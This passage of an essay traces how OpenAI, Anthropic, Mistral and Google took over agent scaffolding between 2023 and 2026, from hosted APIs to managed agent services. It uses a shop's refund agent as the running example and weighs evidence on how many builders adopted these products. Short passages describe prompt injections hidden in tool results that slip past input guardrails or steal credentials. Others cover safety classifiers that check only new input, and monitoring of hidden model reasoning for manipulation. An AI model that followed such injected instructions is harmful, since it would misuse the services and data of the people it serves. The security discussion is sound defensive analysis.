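OpenAI replaced the Assistants API with the Responses API, which it released on 11 March 2025. OpenAI promised in *New tools for building agents* (2025) that a single call could involve several tools and several model turns. The builder sends input, and OpenAI's servers run the agent loop for as long as the model uses only hosted tools. The builder gets back a list of "items" in the order they occurred, including messages, tool calls and summaries of reasoning.

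If the model calls one of the builder's own functions, the response ends there. The builder's code runs the function and sends the result in a new request, which includes the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI looks up the stored history, so the builder doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input each time the model reads it again.

The refund agent would need four requests under this system. The first returns the call to look up the order. The second supplies the order record, and in the same request the model searches the policy on OpenAI's servers and then calls the refund function. The third reports the payment and returns the call to send the email, and the fourth returns the closing message. No request has to stay open while the shop runs its functions, so an employee could take all afternoon to approve the payment.

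At launch, the built-in tools were web search, file search and "computer use", in which the model operates software through mouse and keyboard actions. For computer use, the model returned the actions and the builder's own code carried them out, rather than the model developer's servers, as Willison suspected on launch day.

OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) announced a larger set of tools and features on 21 May. OpenAI brought Code Interpreter over from the Assistants API, and background mode let a task run for several minutes without an open connection while the builder's program checked back for the result.

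The most significant addition was support for remote MCP servers. A builder could now give OpenAI the address of an MCP server, and OpenAI's servers would contact it directly, so the builder's scaffold didn't need its own client. In OpenAI's example, a single request adds a skincare product to the basket of an online shop.

If the shop's payment provider offered refunds through an MCP server, OpenAI would receive the provider's answer directly, so a bug in the shop's code could no longer turn a declined payment into a "success". The provider could still be wrong about its own transaction.

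OpenAI later added conversations, which are long-lived records with their own identifiers. Threads stored only messages, but conversations also store tool calls and their outputs. A builder can continue the same conversation on another device or in another job.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a shell tool, a hosted workspace and a way to compress long histories to the Responses API (InfoQ, 2026). A shell is a program that carries out typed commands. The model proposes the commands, and OpenAI runs them in an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access. A builder whose agent mainly edits files and runs programs could now run nearly all of that work on OpenAI's machines.

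Keeping the history on the server can also affect safety checks. OpenAI offers a faster connection mode that holds the previous response in memory, and in this mode some of its safety classifiers process only new input instead of the full history. This reduces the computation needed for checking, but it could make it harder to notice misuse that only becomes clear over several steps, unless the classifiers retain information from earlier steps.

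### Reasoning that the builder cannot read

The Responses API also addresses a problem OpenAI created by not showing builders the full text of its models' reasoning. OpenAI's newer models reason in text before they answer. In the older chat API, the builder resends the history but cannot resend reasoning it never received, so the model loses its reasoning between calls. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, compare this to a detective who forgets the clues on leaving the room.

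The Responses API keeps the model's reasoning on OpenAI's servers and restores it at the next step. Coffey and Mital, who work at OpenAI, report that this alone raised GPT-5's score on τ-bench by 5%. They also found that the Responses API made 40–80% better use of the cache, which avoids repeating the computation for text the model has already processed.

For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI cannot keep the model's reasoning between requests. Instead, it sends the reasoning to the builder as an encrypted item, which the builder cannot read but can send back with the next request. The API now returns these encrypted items by default.

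In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*, Goedecke argues that hiding the reasoning is the main reason for the new design. He sees no inherent advantage in a stateful API, where the server keeps the history. Caching and parallel tool calls work just as well without one, and other companies' models, such as Claude and DeepSeek, returned their reasoning as ordinary text that builders could resend. He finds it "a bit underhanded" of OpenAI to present a workaround for its own secrecy as a simpler and more flexible product.

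He is right that the 5% gain comes from preserving the reasoning rather than storing the conversation, since encrypted items preserve the reasoning without OpenAI storing anything. His argument is less convincing for the API as a whole, because hosted tools and background mode have their own uses.

Coffey and Mital explain that OpenAI hides raw reasoning because it can contain hallucinations and harmful content, and because revealing it would carry competitive risks. They also quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued that hidden reasoning could help the company monitor its models, for example for signs of manipulating users, provided that the reasoning is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI could examine the reasoning even without the Responses API, because its servers generate it whichever API the builder uses.

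### Why OpenAI closed the Assistants API

The Assistants API never left beta. Coffey and Mital say some developers liked it, but that it "never achieved mass adoption" because its design was limiting and harder to adopt than the chat API. Willison found its replacement, the Responses API, more natural because developers no longer had to think in terms of threads, messages and runs to continue a conversation.

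OpenAI announced its plan to retire the Assistants API when it launched the Responses API in March 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that it gave developers formal notice on 26 August 2025, with closure set for a year later. The Assistants API closed as scheduled on 26 August 2026.

The replacement gave some of the work back to builders. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, threads became conversations, runs became responses, and the builder's application now handles retries, trimming the history and the loop around its own functions. Assistants became "prompts", saved configurations that builders created in OpenAI's dashboard. But in June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire prompts too, on 30 November. It told builders to move the instructions and list of tools, which it had offered to store in 2023, into their own code, where LangChain's users had kept theirs.

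This supports part of Chase's argument. Builders did not adopt a single closed design in large numbers, and OpenAI moved to one that gave them more control. The evidence is weaker for his prediction that companies would refuse to depend on a supplier. By May 2025 OpenAI reported that hundreds of thousands of developers had used the Responses API, although that figure includes people who only tried it and people who did not use its stored state.

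The closure also showed the risk of relying on OpenAI to store conversations. In its guide, OpenAI tells builders to restore old conversations from messages stored in their own applications, because the call that retrieved them from a thread no longer works. Builders had a year to copy their data, but any who had left the only copy with OpenAI and missed the deadline could no longer fetch it that way. In the LangChain post *Your harness, your memory*, Chase (2026) again warned that a builder who uses a closed scaffold gives up control of the agent's memory, though he called the Responses API only a "mildly bad" case of this.

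### Mistral and Google

Other model developers adopted a similar design. The French company Mistral released its Agents API on 27 May 2025. *Build AI agents with the Mistral Agents API* (Willison, 2025) compares it with the product OpenAI had released two months earlier: both store the conversation on the server, run code, and search the web and documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all added support for remote MCP servers within eight days of one another.

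Mistral's *Agents & Conversations* describes objects that closely match OpenAI's. An agent is a saved configuration, a conversation is a stored history, and an entry is one event in that history, such as a message or a tool execution. One agent can hand a task to another. Mistral's servers manage the handoff by default, but builders can manage it themselves.

Google followed in December 2025 with a public beta of its Interactions API. *Interactions API* explains that Google designed its older interface, generateContent, for single requests, and that it had become a poor fit for histories that mix messages, reasoning and tool calls. The new interface could store the history, run tasks in the background and contact remote MCP servers. Google turns storage on by default, but builders can switch it off.

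The Interactions API left beta in June 2026 and became Google's main interface for Gemini. In *Interactions API*, Çevik and Schmid promise to keep supporting the older generateContent interface and to bring new mainline models to it, but they expect the most advanced features for long-running models and agents to appear increasingly on the Interactions API alone.

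## Agent SDKs and hosted agents: whose code runs the loop, and on whose machines

Even with the Responses API, the shop's code has to send a new request each time the model calls one of the shop's functions. A model developer can take over this last part of the loop by writing the code for it, or by both writing and running the code. With an agent SDK (software development kit), OpenAI writes the code, which saves the shop some programming, but the agent still runs on the shop's server. With a hosted agent, OpenAI also runs the code, and the shop's server just passes on the customer's messages and carries out the functions that the model calls.

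The main products compare as follows with the script that Willison wrote for himself in 2023:

| Scaffold | Who wrote the loop | Whose machines run the loop | Where the model's commands normally run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's script (2023) | The builder | The builder's | The builder's machines |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK (March 2025) | OpenAI | The builder's | The builder's machines, or a sandbox company's |
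| Claude Agent SDK (September 2025) | Anthropic | The builder's | The builder's machines |
| Claude Managed Agents (April 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic's machines, or the builder's |
| OpenAI's Agents API (September 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI's machines, the builder's, or a sandbox company's |

### From Swarm to the Agents SDK

OpenAI released a small open-source library called Swarm in 2024. It was for systems of several agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework "Swarm"*. In the notes released with the code, *Swarm (experimental, educational)*, OpenAI told builders not to use it in production and offered no support. Swarm ran almost entirely on the builder's machine and, like the chat API, stored nothing between calls, according to its SourceForge description.

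An agent in Swarm is a set of instructions and tools, and it can hand the conversation to another agent at any point. OpenAI recommended this for systems with many separate abilities and instructions. A shop's assistant might have to recommend shoes, track parcels and pay refunds, and a single prompt that covers all three gets long. With handoffs, each agent needs only the instructions and tools for its own job.

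The Agents SDK replaced Swarm on 11 March 2025, the day the Responses API came out. OpenAI said then that several customers had successfully deployed Swarm, despite the warning. The new library kept handoffs and added guardrails and tracing. In OpenAI's launch example, a shop's triage agent reads the customer's message and passes it either to a shopping assistant that can search the web or to a support agent that can submit refunds. The refund function is a placeholder that always returns "success", and the builder has to replace it with a real one.

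Willison noticed in *OpenAI Agents SDK* that the library treats a handoff almost like a tool. The model "calls" the other agent, and the library swaps in that agent's instructions and tools for the next request. Both agents can use the same model and differ only in their prompts. The triage agent does much the same job as the router in MRKL, except that Karpas and colleagues had to train their router, while the triage agent only needs written instructions.

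Builders can also keep a manager agent in charge. The manager consults the specialist and writes the reply itself. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this use of an agent as a tool from a handoff, after which the specialist answers the customer. The shop might prefer a manager if it wants every reply in the same tone.

A guardrail is a check that the builder defines on an agent's input or output. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud, OpenTelemetry, and the OpenAI Agents SDK* gives the example of a homework tutor with a guardrail that checks whether questions are about homework. The shop could use one to reject messages unrelated to an order. But a check on the customer's message would miss an instruction hidden in the order record's gift message, because that text arrives later, as the result of a tool call.

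### The refund through the Agents SDK

Suppose the shop puts a triage agent in front of its refund agent. It writes the instructions for both, one guardrail, and four functions, for the order record, the refund policy, the payment and the email. The complaint about the broken kettle then goes through these steps:

1. The library, running on the shop's server, applies the guardrail to the complaint and sends the complaint to OpenAI with the triage agent's instructions.
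2. The model calls the handoff to the refund agent. The library switches to that agent's instructions and functions and sends the conversation again.
3. The model calls the function to look up order 4817. The library runs the shop's function and sends back the order record.
4. The model checks the policy in the same way and then calls the refund function. If the shop has asked for human approval at this point, the library waits for an employee's decision before it runs the function.
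5. The model calls the email function, and the library runs it.
6. The model returns a closing message with no call, and the library passes it to the shop's website.

This takes six model requests. The simple scaffold needed five, and the triage step adds one. The shop's programmers no longer have to write the parser, the table of functions or the loop, all of which Willison wrote himself. They can still read and change any line of that code.

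### How tracing works

A trace is a record of one run, made up of "spans", one for each step. The Agents SDK makes traces by default. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, they normally contain the model calls, the tool calls with their outputs, the handoffs, the guardrails, and any extra steps the builder chooses to record. The refund above would produce spans for six model responses, four function calls, one handoff and one guardrail check.

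The code in OpenAI's *Tracing module* shows what each kind of span exports. A span for a function call exports the function's name, input and output. A guardrail span exports only the guardrail's name and whether it was triggered, so the record doesn't show why a message failed. A span for a Responses API call exports only the response's identifier, presumably because OpenAI already has the text. Another kind of span, for model calls in general, exports the full input and output and the model's name.

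The library sends traces to OpenAI by default, as Grafana Labs explains, and builders can view them in a dashboard. With a few lines of code, builders can also send traces elsewhere, either in addition to OpenAI or instead. The SDK's documentation on *Tracing* lists three ways to turn tracing off: a setting on the machine, a line of code for the whole program, or an option for a single run. Organisations with zero data retention cannot use tracing.

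OpenAI's library does not require OpenAI's models. At launch it worked with any model whose supplier offered an interface like OpenAI's chat API, and OpenAI now advertises support for more than 100 other models. The library's MIT licence, which OpenAI (2026) kept for the version of 24 November 2026, lets anyone copy and alter the code. But OpenAI accepts changes to the official version only from collaborators it has approved.

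A shop could therefore run OpenAI's loop around an Anthropic model and send all the model requests to Anthropic. If the shop left tracing on and had an OpenAI account to send the traces to, OpenAI could still receive the text of those requests and replies in the spans for model calls.

Google released its own open-source library, the Agent Development Kit, in April 2025. Google designed it mainly for Gemini but lets builders use other companies' models. It includes ready-made workflows that run agents in a fixed order, in parallel or in a loop, without using a model to choose the next step. Builders can therefore also use it to make the kind of chains that Chase, in 2023, considered more dependable than agents.

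### A coding agent becomes a library

Anthropic started from a finished product, Claude Code, an agent launched in 2025 that works directly on a programmer's files. Anthropic had written a scaffold for it, and developers wanted to use that scaffold for other jobs, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), so the company offered it as the Claude Code SDK. Anthropic renamed it the Claude Agent SDK in September 2025 because, as its *Migrate to Claude Agent SDK* explains, people could use it for much more than coding.

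In OpenAI's launch example, the builder writes a refund function and adds a hosted web search tool. In an example from Anthropic, the builder writes no functions, because the library comes with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The builder permits the agent to use these tools and asks it to find and fix the bug in a file.

Three other parts of the library deal with problems that AutoGPT had already run into:

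- **Context compaction.** When a long task threatens to fill the context, the scaffold has the model write a summary and carries on from that. AutoGPT had left it to the model to save what mattered.
- **Subagents.** An agent can give part of its task to another agent, which works in a context of its own. AutoGPT had a command for this too.
- **Permissions.** The builder decides which tools the agent may use, and whether it may, for example, edit files without asking first.

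The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic borrowed anything from AutoGPT, since long tasks force similar solutions on everyone.

The refund agent would use only a small part of this library. The shop would supply its four functions as custom tools and leave out the tool for running commands on its server, which the agent doesn't need. The shop would also need to check some defaults that suit a programmer's laptop better than a shop's server. The first versions gave every agent Claude Code's instructions unless the builder replaced them, but Anthropic has since switched to a minimal prompt. The library still loads settings and instruction files from the machine it runs on by default. Anthropic advises builders to turn this off in deployed applications so that one person's local customisations don't affect the product.

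Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of its SDK, except for components that have their own licences, while OpenAI releases its library under an open licence. Anthropic also publishes a guide to moving an agent from OpenAI's SDK to its own, which matches the two libraries part by part. If the parts match that well, a builder who adopts one company's SDK may not lose much freedom to switch.

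In April 2026 OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced memory, built-in support for sandboxes from seven outside companies, and tools for working with files, similar to those in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. If a sandbox fails, the SDK can restore the agent's saved state in a new one and continue.

OpenAI also argued in the announcement that the alternatives had drawbacks: libraries meant for any model didn't make full use of the best ones, model developers' SDKs often showed builders too little of the scaffold, and hosted agents restricted where an agent could run and how it could reach sensitive data. Five months later, OpenAI launched its own hosted agent service.

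### AgentKit and its closure

By then, OpenAI had already tried a different way of running agents for builders. *Introducing AgentKit* (6 October 2025) presented a set of products that included Agent Builder, a canvas on which people drew an agent's workflow by dragging and connecting boxes. ChatKit put the finished agent into a website as a chat window. OpenAI also extended Evals, its existing product for testing prompts, to grade whole agent runs.

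OpenAI illustrated Agent Builder with a customer-service workflow. The workflow first checks for attempts to get around the model's rules. An agent then classifies the request, and an if/else box sends it to one of three agents, which handle returns, customers who may leave, and requests for information. The last step checks for made-up answers. In Chase's ranking this is a state machine, so the shop could have used it to put the policy check before every refund.

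Builders could let OpenAI run the finished workflow, or export it as code and run it themselves. One customer quoted at the launch, the finance company Ramp, said it had built an agent for purchasing in a few hours and that the canvas had shortened its rounds of revision by 70%.

On 3 June 2026, less than eight months after the launch, OpenAI announced that Agent Builder and Evals would close on 30 November. It recommended replacing Agent Builder with the Agents SDK or Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, and Evals with a testing tool called Promptfoo. ChatKit stayed, but builders who had relied on OpenAI to run their workflows now had to provide a server.

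In the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), a builder with several clients complained that running the servers would make the work uneconomic. Another reply pointed out that all the clients could share one set of code. The first builder did move to a rented IBM server, which took almost 20 seconds to start up for its first request. A second builder had cut the startup time to about three seconds on Amazon's cloud, but wrote that Agent Builder had been much easier.

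A developer in the forum's parallel thread about prompts, also headed *Deprecation notice*, saw the closures of the Assistants API, Agent Builder and stored prompts as a pattern in which OpenAI kept pushing the agent's state back into builders' own code. This meant more work, the developer said, but afterwards there would be "nothing hosted left for them to deprecate later". That fairly describes what had closed by the summer, but in the autumn OpenAI again offered to store builders' sessions and run their loops. OpenAI seems to have given up on dashboards for designing agents, but not on hosting agents.

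### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic launched its hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, in April 2026. The builder describes an agent (a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails) and an environment (a sandbox, its network rules and the software installed in it). Each run is a session, which pairs an agent with an environment. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* gives the price as the usual token charge plus $0.08 for each hour a session is active. A session that took two minutes to handle a refund would add about a quarter of a cent to the token charge.

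Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* begins with a failed design in which the engineers put a session's scaffold, files and record of what had happened into one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it froze, the engineers could not tell from outside whether the cause was a bug, a lost message or a failed machine. To find out, they had to open the container, which often held a customer's data.

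So they split the system into three. The scaffold calls the model and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox runs commands and holds files. The session log records every model call, tool call and result, and it is append-only, which means that new events go at the end and nothing overwrites the old ones. The parts communicate through a few simple operations:

1. The scaffold treats the sandbox like any other tool. It sends a name and an input, and gets text back: execute(name, input) → string.
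2. It writes each event to the log as it happens, with emitEvent(id, event).
3. If the sandbox dies, the scaffold reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can decide to try again in a new sandbox.
4. If the scaffold itself crashes, the system starts another one with wake(sessionId). The new scaffold reads the log with getSession(id) and continues from the last event.

Suppose the scaffold crashes after the kettle refund but before the email. The log shows that the refund succeeded, so the replacement scaffold can go straight to the email. Recovery is harder if the crash comes after the shop's code has moved the money but before the result reaches the log. The log then contains a refund call with no result, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. To prevent that, the shop's refund function would have to recognise the repeated request, as it should with any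 scaffold.

The log also makes compaction less risky. A summary always leaves something out, and nobody can be sure which details a later step will need. Managed Agents keeps the full history in the log, so the scaffold can fetch any part of it with getEvents() and put it back in the model's context.

Separating the scaffold from the sandbox also improved security. In the single container, the model's code ran alongside the passwords and access tokens for the customer's systems. To steal them, a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its environment. Anthropic now keeps most of these credentials in a separate vault. When the model calls an outside service, a go-between program fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the scaffold ever holds it. An injected instruction can no longer steal the credentials in the vault, though it could still make the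 agent misuse a service it has permission to call.

The change also made agents faster, because the model can start work before a sandbox exists, and some sessions never need one. Anthropic found that the median wait for the first word of a reply fell by about 60%, and the wait in the slowest cases fell by more than 90%.

A builder can run the sandbox inside a private network instead of on Anthropic's machines, so that the files and the agent's commands stay on the builder's own machines. The builder can also let Anthropic reach MCP servers in that network through a tunnel. Anthropic still runs the loop and keeps the session log.

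### OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a similar service, as a public beta, on 10 September. OpenAI runs the Codex scaffold for the builder, including compaction and subagents. It charges for tokens and tools but adds no fee for the service. The scaffold's code is public, so builders can read how it coordinates the model, the tools and the context. This partly answers Chase's complaint about secrecy in the Assistants API.

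OpenAI's *Architecture* sets out three choices for the environment. One is to have none, which is enough for an agent that only calls outside services. Another is a sandbox that OpenAI creates and manages, where an agent can run scripts or edit files. By default this sandbox can reach the whole internet, but builders can block access or list the permitted sites.

In the third arrangement the builder supplies the environment, which can be anything from a cloud server to a laptop. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how that environment connects to OpenAI. The builder starts a small program there, called an executor, which contacts OpenAI and waits for instructions. When the model wants to run a command, OpenAI's scaffold sends it to the executor, which runs it and returns the result. The executor always opens the connection, so the builder's network doesn't have to accept incoming connections.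 Code that the agent writes can read the executor's key, but the key only connects environments.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, agents on the service have been able to schedule their own follow-up work since 23 October. A week later OpenAI introduced automatic review, in which a model approves or refuses some of the agent's requests for tools and permissions, based on the conversation and the risk. This saves people from approving every step, but it relies on one model to judge another's requests.

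Hosted sessions produce traces by default, as the Agents SDK does. OpenAI's *Tracing* analyzes one recorded session in which a main agent and two subagents worked for 97 seconds. They produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls and used 252,468 tokens, with the subagents using just under half. About 99% of the tokens were text that the models read rather than wrote. An agent rereads its instructions and history at every step, which is why model developers put so much work into compaction and caching.

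### The refund as a hosted session

The refund agent doesn't edit files or run commands, so the shop can do without a sandbox. It registers its four functions with the Agents API, and the complaint goes through like this:

1. The shop's server creates a session with the agent's configuration and the customer's message.
2. OpenAI's scaffold calls the model, which asks for order 4817. The scaffold passes this call to the shop's server.
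3. The shop's server runs the function and returns the order record. The scaffold adds it to the session and calls the model again.
4. The policy check, the payment and the email follow in the same way.
5. The model writes its closing message, and the turn ends.

The session stays available after the turn ends. If the customer writes the next day that the money hasn't arrived, the shop sends the new message to the same session, and the model can continue from the existing history.

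The model needs five requests, as it did with the simplest scaffold, but the shop's server only answers calls and doesn't make any of those requests. If the server goes offline after the policy check, the agent can be left waiting until it returns. The shop's own code still issues the refund, unless the payment provider offers refunds through an MCP server.

### Context anxiety, and who should maintain the scaffold

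Model developers argue that the scaffold and the model belong together because each new model changes what the scaffold should do. Anthropic's main example is a behavior called "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model neared its context limit, it wrapped up its work too early, even though it had room left. Anthropic added context resets to the scaffold to correct this. When its engineers ran the same scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets no longer served a purpose.

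A builder who had written similar resets would have had the same problem and might not have noticed it, because a workaround that is no longer needed doesn't break anything. The agent keeps doing extra work, which the builder pays for. With a hosted agent, the model developer removes the workaround for everyone. Anthropic adds that compaction, tool execution and caching work differently on Claude than on other models, so a scaffold meant for all of them may not work very well with any.

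In this example, though, Anthropic's own scaffold went out of date within one model. Anthropic found this out by running the old scaffold on the new model, which any builder can do on the day a model comes out. Anthropic's advantage is a head start, because it can test a model before release. That matters a lot to a small shop with no time for such tests. It matters less to a firm whose business is selling a support agent, which has to test its agent on each new model anyway and might not want a supplier to change the scaffold between tests. OpenAI offers its scaffold in versions, which should reduce that risk.

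The figures that favour first-party scaffolds come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported that in its own tests on creating structured files, Managed Agents raised the success rate by up to 10 points over "a standard prompting loop". The gain was largest on the hardest problems, which would be expected if the scaffold helps with long tasks. At its launch, OpenAI quoted one customer, Ciridae, whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it switched to the Agents API. Neither comparison was between a hosted agent and a well-tuned independent scaffold on the same model, which is the comparison a builder would need to choose between them.

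The shop could also use a scaffold that the model developer keeps up to date and still run every step of the loop itself. Anthropic improves the loop in its SDK along with Claude Code, and builders get the changes by installing an update on their own machines. OpenAI publishes the Codex scaffold, so outsiders can study and copy each change. The better reasons to hand over the loop have little to do with the model. They include sessions that survive a crash, credentials that the agent's code cannot reach, and not having to look after a server.

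## How much agent building moved to the model developers

By September 2026, a builder could get every part of an agent from the company that trained the model. The first premise of the oversight argument, that agent building moved to these companies, depends on how many builders chose to do so.

A model developer can copy an open pattern into its own product, even if no builder uses the copy. Builders can switch to that product and give up their own code or an open library. If enough of them switch, the open version may die out, which would be displacement. Of these three outcomes, oversight depends on switching. If the shop keeps running a script from March 2023, OpenAI learns nothing more about the shop's refunds by offering threads and traces to other people. Displacement would matter because it would leave builders with no open alternative.

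Within about a year of LangChain's launch, OpenAI had put its own versions of the message buffer, the vector store and the agent loop into its API. This copying is well documented, but it is harder to measure how much builders have switched to OpenAI's versions, partly because they can switch one layer at a time. A team might rely on OpenAI's models for structured tool calls and still write the loop, memory and tools itself.

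### What builders report using

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest look at working agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had an agent in production and six were running a pilot. None used a scaffold from a model developer. Seventeen had written their own and called the model's API directly, two used LangChain or its sister library LangGraph, and one used DSPy, another open library.

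Some teams said they wrote their own code because they had to connect the agent to company systems in ways that a ready-made library made difficult. Others said the loop was simple enough to write themselves, or that security rules banned certain outside libraries. Two teams built prototypes with libraries such as CrewAI, then rewrote them for production.

An online survey by the same researchers had a different result. Of the 29 people with deployed agents who answered its question about frameworks, about 61% used one from a third party. LangChain and LangGraph led with 25%, while OpenAI's Swarm had 3.6%, or one person. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and advertised the survey at events and on a course for people who build agents, so neither sample is representative. They offer the results as qualitative evidence rather than as estimates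 of how common each practice is. But in both the interviews and the survey, few of these builders had adopted a model developer's scaffold in 2025, when hosted agents did not yet exist.

The best evidence for switching is more recent. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) reports on a survey that Qualtrics ran in April and May 2026. The 554 respondents, mostly in the United States and Britain, were engineers and engineering leaders who already used agents. Asked which frameworks they used to build agents, they most often named OpenAI's products. Among respondents who rated their company as successful with agents, 51.1% chose OpenAI's Agents SDK, compared with 30.2% of everyone else. These figures imply that just under half of all respondents chose it.

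That is far above anything in the 2025 data. Some of the increase is probably real, since the SDK was only a month old when the interviews began. But Temporal, which sells software for coordinating agents, recruited people who use agents, most often to write code. They didn't have to have deployed an agent of their own, and they could select a product in the survey without having a working agent that runs on it.

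Coding may be a special case. In Stack Overflow's May 2026 survey, *Agents on a leash*, 70% of the developers who coordinated several agents every day used Claude Code, and 18% used OpenAI's SDK. Claude Code is a finished agent, so many of these developers may have had little reason to build one. Developers who coordinated several agents were also a minority, since 69% of respondents used a single agent.

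Records from running software avoid some of the problems with surveys. Datadog, whose products monitor other companies' systems, looked for agent frameworks in the code of its customers' services. Its *State of AI Engineering* reports that the share of organisations using one rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. The count puts LangChain and OpenAI's SDK in the same category and leaves out Google's Agent Development Kit and the Claude Agent SDK, so it can't show whether builders moved towards the model developers. Many of the remaining 82% may only send single requests to a model, rather than write their own scaffolds.

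### The model developers' own figures

In March 2025, OpenAI said that Chat Completions, its older chat API, was still its most widely adopted API. More than three million developers used OpenAI's APIs then, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI just updated its most important product. And no, it's not ChatGPT*. Ten weeks later, OpenAI said "hundreds of thousands" of developers had used the new Responses API. That could mean from 200,000 to just under a million, or about 7% to a third of the three million. Even 200,000 in ten weeks is fast, but the figure includes everyone who tried the API once.

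OpenAI also reported that these developers had processed "trillions of tokens". *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put the average for OpenAI's entire API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day later that year. If "trillions" meant fewer than ten, the new API handled about as many tokens in its first ten weeks as the entire API later handled in a day. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's total volume was probably lower in the spring.

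Tokens are also a poor way to count agents. A program that summarises documents uses many tokens without being an agent. Agents reread their history at every step, so a few long sessions can use more tokens than thousands of short sessions that each handle a refund.

After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Mital was still trying to persuade builders to switch to the Responses API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI leader admits way too much confusion about Responses API posts thread* quotes a founder whose team had not switched because it wanted "fine-grained control over our agentic processes". Mital replied that the Responses API allowed this too, since builders could keep managing the conversation themselves. He was right, but this makes adoption of the API harder to interpret, because a builder can use it while storing nothing with OpenAI and running the whole agent loop on its own systems.

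Since September 2026, OpenAI has accepted tool calls with GPT-6 Astra only through the Responses API. In March 2025 it had promised to keep bringing new models to Chat Completions when their capabilities didn't depend on built-in tools or multiple model calls. Astra is available in Chat Completions, but without tools, so builders there have to switch to Responses to use it in an agent. Adoption figures from this point on will partly reflect that rule rather than what builders prefer.

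The customers Anthropic has named for its hosted service include Rakuten, which used it for specialist agents in sales and finance, and Notion, which runs its Custom Agents on it. These examples show that some large firms let Anthropic run their agent loop, but not how many.

### What happened to the open projects

AutoGPT and BabyAGI faded. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, studied the GitHub records of 15 open agent frameworks up to March 2026. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone, but more than 65% of its early contributors did not return within 90 days of their first contribution. The researchers suggest that people lost interest because AutoGPT got stuck in loops that used up their API credits. Its growth fell sharply within a few months, before OpenAI released the Assistants API, so OpenAI's later agent products should not be credited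 with displacing it.

LangChain, the project most exposed to competition from OpenAI, kept growing. By March 2026 it had 5,362 code contributors, compared with 438 for OpenAI's Agents SDK and 621 for Google's kit. LangChain is much older, but it also gained contributors faster, averaging roughly 130 a month over its existence, compared with fewer than 40 for OpenAI's kit and fewer than 60 for Google's. Zhang and colleagues also identified 590 people who had contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation, and about 82% of them had worked on LangChain.

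These contributor counts can understate use, because most builders install a library without contributing to it, and a company that limits who may change its official code will have fewer contributors however many people use it. Automated systems inflate download counts, as they do for MCP, so those counts can overstate use.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) comes closer to measuring use by checking which frameworks appear in other projects' code. MetaGPT had 48,700 stars but appeared in only two repositories, while LangGraph had 9,600 stars and appeared in 26. LangGraph's monthly use rose quickly after early 2025, around the time OpenAI released its own SDK. BabyAGI showed no sustained use. The counts are small and cover only public code, but there is no sign in them that first-party libraries were replacing the open ones.

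Both could grow partly because they work together. LangChain adopted function calling and kept its own loop, so OpenAI's product replaced only the least reliable part of the library. Builders can also move between models. The routing service OpenRouter connects users to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, and by December 2025 it served more than five million developers, according to Aubakirova and Midha.

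Builders can avoid the model developers' servers by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models. The other three used open models because of the cost of heavy use or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. One of the three had fine-tuned a model for maintaining infrastructure and ran it on its company's existing hardware.

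The first premise is therefore true of some layers and doubtful for others. Structured tool calls became standard, but only some builders adopted stored conversations and hosted tools. In 2025, most of the teams with known designs still wrote the agent loop themselves. The figures for 2026 suggest wider use of OpenAI's SDK, but they are too imprecise to show how much of the loop has moved to the model developers, and an SDK normally runs on the builder's machines anyway.

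### Reasons for the move, and fears of lock-in

The companies mostly presented their agent products as a way to save work. When OpenAI launched the Responses API and the Agents SDK, it said customers had needed long rounds of prompt revision and custom code to get agents into production. Coffey and Mital add that hosted tools save time because the results don't have to pass through the builder's servers. For hosted agents, Anthropic and OpenAI both emphasised the value of updating the scaffold to suit each new model.

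Revenue was also an obvious incentive. At launch OpenAI charged $25 to $30 for a thousand web searches, depending on the model, and $2.50 for a thousand file searches. It also charges for tokens, and an agent that works for hours uses a lot of them.

Critics worried that builders would be locked in. Chase's warning in 2023 concerned how agents were designed, but by 2026 the dispute was largely about price and access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that in January Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from using its flat-rate subscriptions. These tools had gained access by imitating Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said they caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. Users suspected that the real reason was cost, since heavy use covered by a $200 monthly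 plan could cost more than $1,000 through the API. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the decision "very customer hostile".

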